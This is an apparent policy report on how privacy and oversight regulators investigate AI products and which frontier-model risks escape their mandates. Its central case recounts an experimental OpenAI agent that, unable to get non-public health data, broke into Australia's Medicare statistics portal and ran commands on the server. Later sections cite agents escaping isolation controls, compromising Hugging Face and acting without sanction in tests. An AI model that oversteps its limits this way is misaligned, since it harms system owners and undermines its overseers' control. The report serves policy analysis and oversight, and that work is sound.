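Canada's privacy commissioner described his office's methods in two 2026 reports, one on ChatGPT and one on Grok. The ChatGPT report, which he issued jointly with the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and two other provincial offices, shows a much wider range of work than the Grok report.

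| Method | What it can show | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | What the maker intended, tested and left untested | Yes | Yes, written answers |
| Questioning engineers | Decisions that nobody wrote down | Yes | Not listed |
| Testing from outside | What an ordinary user sees | Yes | Not listed |
| Inspecting training data | Whose information the maker used and what its filters missed | Not listed | Not listed |
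| Testing with internal access | How the model behaves without its filters | Not listed | Not listed |

Reading documents takes skill because the reader has to notice what is missing. OpenAI sent the offices results from its own tests, mostly through its lawyers, but it had never measured how accurate its models were about people. A reader who only checked the scores would have missed this important gap.

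The investigators interviewed several OpenAI employees by video, at the company's San Francisco headquarters and at the federal office in Gatineau, Quebec. In the federal office's technical laboratory, they opened ChatGPT accounts, checked how often the accuracy warning appeared, exported their own data, and tried to work out whom ChatGPT treated as a public figure.

This kind of testing is good at finding problems that every user meets, such as a confusing export file, but much worse at finding rare errors. If a model misreads one housing application in 50, an investigator who submits n test applications has a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of seeing at least one error. That chance is about 64 percent with 50 applications, and reaching 95 percent takes about 150. Measuring whether the model misreads one ethnic group's applications more often would take far more test applications.

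Outside tests can also miss a bias completely. In the earlier example, the tool never received applicants' ethnicity but favoured people with a five-year local rental record, which minority applicants were less likely to have. An investigator who submitted pairs of applications that were identical except for the names would find no difference. She would need the real applicants' records to find the gap.

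Internal access lets investigators check things that outside testers can't. If ChatGPT refuses to discuss Dana, the nurse who asked OpenAI to delete her data, a tester can't tell whether the model has no information about her or a filter blocked the answer. An investigator with access to the model could switch off the filter and ask again. To inspect the training data, the investigator could search for a sample of known people and count how many names the privacy filter had failed to remove. The dataset is too large for anyone to read, so this work needs programmers as well as lawyers.

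The lighter method in the Grok case let the Canadian office finish in months instead of years. But it left the office unable to say how well the new safeguards worked, whereas Brazil's privacy authority could judge X's fixes from its own tests.

### How offices fill the gaps

The offices have begun to hire specialists. Ireland's commission has a deputy commissioner in charge of regulatory technology and ran two recruitment competitions for regulatory technologists in 2025. The European Ombudsman has hired one AI officer, mainly to oversee the office's own use of AI. The headcounts in the first table combine technologists with lawyers and complaint handlers, so they are a poor measure of technical skill.

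The evidence is strongest for joint investigations. The four Canadian offices investigated ChatGPT together to share expertise and avoid duplicating work, and one set of interviews and laboratory tests supported findings under four statutes. Cooperation didn't make the investigation quick, but a provincial office would have struggled to do all this alone.

Cooperation also takes staff time. In 2025 Ireland's commission received 1,015 requests for assistance from other European regulators and took part in more than 140 meetings of the European Data Protection Board.

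The Board pays a pool of outside experts to carry out projects that national authorities can use. Their work includes a method for auditing AI systems and a guide to the privacy risks of language models. These save small authorities from starting from scratch, but they don't give investigators access to a company's systems, and it is hard to trace their effect on any particular case.

Forums of digital regulators bring privacy authorities together with the offices that oversee competition, broadcasting or online safety. Australia's forum published a working paper on models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, according to the OAIC's (2025) annual report. Ireland's forum produced a short guide to digital regulation, and Canada's forum supplied the definition of a deepfake that the privacy commissioner used in the Grok case. Shared definitions are useful, but none of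 these examples involves regulators testing a system together. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom belong to the same forum but opened separate Grok investigations because they enforce different laws.

Since 2023, the Dutch privacy authority has had a unit that coordinates the supervision of algorithms. The unit tracks risks across sectors, publishes regular reports on them and works with other Dutch regulators. Creating it gave the authority no new enforcement powers. The authority's best-known algorithm finding, on the tax office's use of nationality in the childcare benefits affair, came in 2020, before the unit existed. The unit's warnings may have led organisations to fix problems quietly, but that would be difficult to show.

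AI safety institutes probably have the skills that privacy authorities most need, since their main job is testing models. Australia's institute is supposed to advise existing regulators, but Canada's commissioner didn't list help from a safety institute among his sources in either case. The institutes have no enforcement powers and often depend on developers to give them access voluntarily. A developer may be less willing to give access if the results could reach a regulator that can fine it. The institutes may also test for different risks. Checking whether a model can help an intruder break into a computer shows little about whether it reveals people's addresses.

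### Is legal access the bigger problem?

One view is that these offices mainly lack access to companies' systems, and that more engineers would achieve little while companies can refuse that access. The ChatGPT case supports this view, because OpenAI refused to let the offices examine its systems even though they had a laboratory, an experienced team and plenty of time.

All nine offices compared earlier can compel documents in some form, and the GDPR lets European authorities demand access to a company's premises and data processing equipment. But these powers are harder to use against a developer whose engineers and computers are in California. An office may also choose not to use them, as Australia's Ombudsman did over Robodebt when he asked for documents instead of demanding them.

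Calls for stronger laws can also be about legal powers rather than staff or technical skill. After the Grok findings, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, asked for modern privacy laws, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026). The power to issue orders and fines would help him once he had found a breach, but it wouldn't by itself let his staff run tests inside xAI.

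The Grok case also weakens the argument about access, because anyone with an account could test the product. Reuters reporters did so with photographs of themselves and one another. The Canadian office may have had good reasons not to, including speed and the awkwardness of making sexual images to investigate them, but it could have tested Grok without the company's cooperation.

Access therefore seems to be the main obstacle to investigating how a developer trained a model, while staff time and skill matter more for products that people use every day. Regulators can easily reach a city housing department, which will usually hand over its files if they insist. It is harder for them to find someone who can analyse thousands of applications while complaints accumulate.

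A legislature could ease both shortages by letting an office require a company to run a specified test on its own model and hand over the raw results, with penalties for false answers. The company would supply the computers and most of the engineers. The office would still need a few people who could design a good test and recognise a suspicious result, but even a small budget could probably cover their salaries.

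## Which risks from frontier models fall outside all their mandates?

More staff and better skills help an office only with matters its statute covers. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and no privacy, human rights or ombudsman office had clear authority over the company. Several larger risks from frontier models (the most capable ones) fall even further outside what these offices can investigate.

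### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI was running an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on health spending. The site belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, the model ran commands on the server, read program files and settings, and created a small test file.

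This happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Some accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in California. Most of the later dates come from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts these in chronological order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
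| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have heard by now |
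| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese speaks about the breach in public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency, and had known about the breach for at least 29 of them. Australian officials made it public before the company did (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). That explanation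 is believable, and no Australian rule required them to do anything else.

OpenAI said in its September email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that the portal held aggregate data, which makes OpenAI's finding plausible. Albanese also said that no personal details appeared to have been taken, though an investigation was continuing. Much of the public evidence about what the agent read still comes from OpenAI.

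### Which Australian office could have acted?

Under the Privacy Act's data breach scheme, an organisation must notify the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) and the people affected if someone gains unauthorised access to personal information it holds and this is likely to cause at least one person serious harm that the organisation hasn't been able to prevent. If it only suspects such a breach, it must quickly assess whether one has happened.

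On the published facts, the Medicare breach doesn't qualify for notification, because nobody has found that the agent read personal information. Even if the agent had copied patient records, the scheme would not have fixed the delay. The duty to notify falls on the organisation that held the records, in this case Services Australia, which couldn't report a breach it didn't know about. OpenAI knew, but the scheme doesn't require intruders to report breaches.

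An office can usually take a case only if it involves personal information, a protected characteristic or right, a public body's conduct, or a complaint or harm. The table shows whether the breach, and a worse version of it, would meet those conditions.

| Office | The breach as reported | If the agent had copied patient records |
|---|---|---|
| OAIC | Probably no case | Could investigate Services Australia's security and the way OpenAI collected the records |
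| Australian Human Rights Commission | No discrimination, so it could only comment | Could look at the agency's part, since privacy is a human right |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Could examine how Services Australia secured the site and handled the email | The same, probably with complaints from patients |
| eSafety Commissioner | No harmful online content, so no case | No case unless someone published the records |

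Only the OAIC could plausibly have pursued OpenAI, and only in the worse version. The Ombudsman could ask useful questions about the inbox, such as why an email about a break-in sat unread for a day and a half, but the company's conduct is outside that office's mandate.

White quotes Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, as saying that many of the companies calling for more regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". She added that frontier firms have largely ignored cybersecurity rules that are directly relevant to what they do.

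Kind is right about a large part of the companies' work. The Privacy Act requires a company to take reasonable steps to protect the personal information it holds, so an AI developer that gives an agent unrestricted access to a system full of users' chats could breach it. But the security duty covers only the information an organisation itself holds. It makes Services Australia responsible for securing its patient records, and does much less about an outsider's agent that tries to get into its systems, particularly when those systems hold no patient records.

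Criminal law covers break-ins, but those carried out by an AI model can be hard to prosecute. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in July 2026, the law firm Sparke Helmore wrote that prosecutors must prove a person intended the unauthorised access or modification, which is difficult if the model acted outside its instructions. The firm also noted that much of the evidence would be abroad. The same reasoning applies to the Medicare breach. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he didn't directly answer, according to Information Age.

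### Eighteen recommendations

The government ordered a rapid review in September and released its 18 recommendations on 10 November. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that the timing and method of OpenAI's notice were inadequate. It also criticised the government's own arrangements, which agencies had designed for malicious attacks and not for an agent that nobody had told to attack. Staff weren't sure whether the incident was new in kind, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on.

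The recommendations cover roughly four subjects:

- **Relations with developers.** The government should exchange staff and information with frontier companies and encourage them to do research and safety work in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them.
- **Reporting.** It should consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that agents cause. It should also look at ways to encourage reports of near misses.
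- **Criminal law.** It should consider penalties for the worst regulatory breaches, and a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm.
- **Its own defences.** Agencies should train staff, strengthen basic security and connect fewer systems to the internet. Those responsible for national crisis plans should report by the end of 2026 on how AI affects them, and the AI Safety Institute should work out what capacity it needs.

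The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but agreeing to "consider" a duty doesn't create one. The local presence idea is sensible, because regulators have much more success with companies that have offices and staff in the country. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reported that the near-miss proposal might include protections like Australia's existing limits on how the government can use information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents. Such protections should produce more reports, but they could also prevent the OAIC from using information about a privacy breach that a developer has disclosed to another part of government.

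Under a failure-to-prevent offence, prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter the portal, only that the model caused harm and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. In the Medicare case, a court would probably spend most of its time on whether reading aggregate health statistics counts as harm.

### The planned regulator

On the same day, Albanese announced the planned regulator for frontier AI companies. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported six proposed duties. The companies would have to:

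- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- allow independent evaluation
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- respond as the government updates its standards

Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the proposed standards would apply to all frontier companies operating in Australia. There is no bill yet.

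The words "throughout development" matter because the Medicare agent was an experimental model inside OpenAI that Australians couldn't buy or download. A rule that applied only after a model's release would not have covered it. If the final act covers development, the duties on security controls and rapid notice could both have applied in June. When reporters asked Albanese whether they would have, he didn't say.

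No bill has passed yet, and most of the practical response so far has come from the government. After the breach, officials told departments to urgently review the security of their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

### The same test on larger risks

The Medicare breach at least involved a public agency and a database, but the most serious risks from frontier models can meet none of the conditions until the harm has happened.

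| Risk | Closest an existing office can get | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | A human rights body can advise on the right to life | Test the model or delay its release |
| Offensive cyber capability | A privacy authority can penalise poor security around personal information | Limit what the model can do |
| Models that resist correction or shutdown | A privacy authority can act if an agent mishandles people's data | Judge how the developer trains and contains the model |
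| Rapid automated AI research | A privacy authority can ask whose data trained the next model | Slow the research or inspect the safeguards |

Suppose a developer finds in its own tests that a new model can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous pathogen. The model learned this from laboratory protocols and virus sequences, which aren't personal information. It hasn't treated anyone worse than anyone else. No public agency has made a decision, and there is nobody to complain until an attack happens. The evidence is in the company's confidential test results, which these offices have no reason to demand. By August 2025, OpenAI had warned that GPT-5 might help novices in this way, and Google had given a similar warning about one of its models.

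Privacy authorities can address offensive cyber capability indirectly, because they enforce security duties. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords and no second login step. If the devices held personal information, a European or Australian privacy authority could penalise their owners for the poor security, much as an Australian court did in the Australian Clinical Labs case. Better passwords would have stopped this attacker, but they would not stop a model that finds flaws nobody knew about. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

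Privacy law may also let regulators act against poor protection of model weights, though I haven't seen one do so. A thief who steals the weights gets all the model's abilities without the developer's filters. If a model contains personal data, as the European Data Protection Board thinks many do, the GDPR's security duty should apply to its weights. A European authority could then penalise a developer that protected them badly. This would not cover models that count as anonymous or models whose developers publish the weights.

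The third risk is that a model resists when people try to correct it or switch it off. There is some evidence of agents acting without permission in tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which recorded 19 events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

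The Medicare agent seems only to have gone past a boundary to finish a task, not to have resisted shutdown. But the offices are badly placed to deal with either. Their closest rules concern human control over decisions about a person. A bank can satisfy those rules by giving a loan officer the power to overturn a credit score, but that doesn't affect whether the developer's engineers can stop the model.

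Automated AI research is the hardest of the four risks for these offices to reach. A developer could have AI agents design and run the experiments that produce its next model, which could then do the same for its successor. If this went fast enough, capabilities might grow more quickly than anyone could test them. All of it could happen inside one company, before there is a product or a customer. A privacy authority could ask what data the agents used, but getting an answer might take years, since Canada's investigation of ChatGPT took three.

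### The account in Tumbler Ridge

Some gaps concern what a company knows about its users. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent conversations. Some employees had wanted to alert the police, but the company decided not to because it didn't see a credible and imminent threat. It contacted the police after the shooting.

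A privacy commissioner could examine whether OpenAI handled those conversations lawfully. Canada's federal privacy act lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but doesn't require it to. A human rights body would find no discrimination, and an ombudsman would have no public agency to investigate. So OpenAI alone set the threshold for calling the police.

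It isn't obvious that the law should force companies to report more. With a low threshold, the police would receive reports about many people who were writing fiction or venting, and companies would have more reason to read private conversations. Privacy authorities know how to weigh that kind of trade-off, so they would be useful advisers on a reporting rule, but a legislature would have to write one first.

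### A count of rules in twenty jurisdictions

Australia's gaps are common elsewhere, according to the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, a working paper from August 2026. They chose 20 jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of frontier models but have some influence over how companies use them. They read the laws, guidance and strategies of each one and recorded individual provisions on four subjects:

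- assessing severe risks
- evaluating models
- prohibiting and detecting dangerous conduct
- reporting serious incidents

Where they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provision, they recorded that too. The figures describe the position on 30 July 2026.

Sixteen of the 20 had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Three quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI. Of 144 bodies involved in governing AI, nine were dedicated AI regulators, and about four in five had mandates older than general-purpose models. Prohibitions covered what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so regulators mostly have to wait for harm before they can act. Nearly all the bodies that evaluate models had no power to act on their findings, and only the EU legally required developers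 to have their models evaluated.

These numbers support the idea that older offices do much of the work, and that their authority extends little, if at all, to the model itself. But a count gives a vague sentence in a strategy the same weight as an enforceable section of an act, so 22 percent could understate or overstate how much law there is. Documents alone can't show how often a regulator uses its powers. The sample also leaves out the United States and China, where the main developers are, so it can't show whether those countries cover the gap.

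### A survey of experts

In an Australian survey, the charity Good Ancestors asked 64 specialists in AI and public policy, from universities, law firms and AI companies, whether existing government measures were good enough to address five threats from general-purpose AI. Australians for AI Safety announced the results in August 2025 in *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*.

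A large majority of respondents thought current measures were inadequate for each of the five threats, including 86 percent for misuse of open-weight models and 80 percent for unauthorised actions by agents. They judged four of the five threats at least a realistic possibility within five years. Their highest priority was models that give people dangerous abilities, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They rated the consequences as "severe", meaning 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage, though 42 percent chose a worse category.

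The survey is better evidence about gaps in the law than about how many people would die. Specialists can read a statute and see that nobody is responsible for a risk, but they have little data for estimating yearly deaths from an attack that hasn't happened. The survey also included only 64 people, and experts who worry about these threats may have been more willing to take part.

The organisers aren't neutral. In *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on cybersecurity, the charity Good Ancestors says it helps to organise Australians for AI Safety, a campaign group, and the survey announcement argues for an Australian AI act. The two studies aren't entirely independent either, because Schwab and colleagues did their work in a programme at Arcadia Impact, whose head of AI safety contributed to the survey. Still, the warning about agents came ten months before the Medicare breach, in a country whose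 government then chose to rely on its existing laws.

### Laws for frontier developers

A few laws do apply to the developers of these models because of what the models can do. The EU AI Act is the broadest. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, and the Act places further duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk", which it presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

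The European Commission's AI Office supervises these duties, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National privacy authorities and equality bodies do not enforce them, even where they have other work under the Act. The duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so an internal experiment such as the Medicare agent may not be covered.

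California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines to include help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use, which makes SB 53 one of the few laws with any bearing on automated AI research.

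New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state attorney general can sue them. An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

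All of these laws leave gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the California and EU rules that found neither requires companies to report near misses or to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident in California, since nobody was hurt. Australia's review raised near misses, and it would be worth keeping them in the bill, because an agent that enters a statistics portal today could be the best available warning of one that enters a hospital system later.

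### Who should take on these risks?

One option is to widen the mandates of the existing offices, which already have legal independence, investigators and public recognition. Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the Australian government's July priorities, which include a digital duty of care as well as privacy reform. Both would extend something an existing regulator does. Putting a privacy commissioner in charge of biological weapons risks would be much odder. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner is already short of staff, and its work on consent and disclosure would not help it judge a virology test.

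A new regulator could hire for the job, and its statute could attach duties to developers directly, but it would start without staff or experience. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked after the announcement, "Where are those people in the plan?" A regulator in a country without frontier developers also has to regulate companies whose engineers and models are abroad. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks such countries can do little to constrain frontier development and should govern how people use AI instead.

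Whether Leicht is right depends partly on how companies respond to national rules. After the GDPR, many firms rebuilt their data systems once and used them everywhere. With AI, a developer can keep the same model and write extra documents for the strict market, so a rule that only requires paperwork changes nothing elsewhere. A rule that requires safeguards inside the model could have a wider effect, because maintaining a separate version for each country is expensive. Australia's proposed duties include both kinds. Large markets also have more influence than small ones. A company that found Australia's terms too demanding could leave, as Clearview left Canada, and its agents could still reach Australian websites from California.

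The third option is to link the safety institutes to enforcement, as Australia intends to do. Under the November plan, the institute would test a model and the regulator could penalise a developer that refused the test. This would make good use of scarce testers and fix the weakness that Schwab and colleagues found in nearly every evaluation body. But companies may become less open with an institute once its findings can lead to fines. A legal duty to allow evaluation reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since a company can comply with a test without telling the testers what else to look for.

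OpenAI has asked governments to require frontier developers to meet safety and security standards. Its support makes legislation easier to pass, but it wants harmonised rules, and companies that help write a standard tend to favour one they can already meet.

There is a good case for leaving the older offices' mandates unchanged. Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, has argued that near-term harms call for consumer protection and familiar regulation, while frontier risks require a government to act before it has full evidence. Privacy commissioners and ombudsmen are good at handling near-term harms. They earn public trust by hearing the facts of a case and giving reasons, and courts overturn them when they go beyond the evidence. Asking them to act on forecasts would put that trust at risk. The Australian Government is also reviewing the law in individual sectors,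 including copyright and healthcare, and those reviews can deal with most uses of AI without changing the offices' mandates.

I think their mandates should stay mostly as they are, as long as another body is responsible for the models. If none is, leaving the mandates alone would leave the gap open. It would still be worth requiring the frontier regulator to tell the OAIC when an incident may involve personal information, and letting the OAIC ask the institute for help with technical questions. The OAIC would then have had a second source for the claim that no personal information was involved in the Medicare case.
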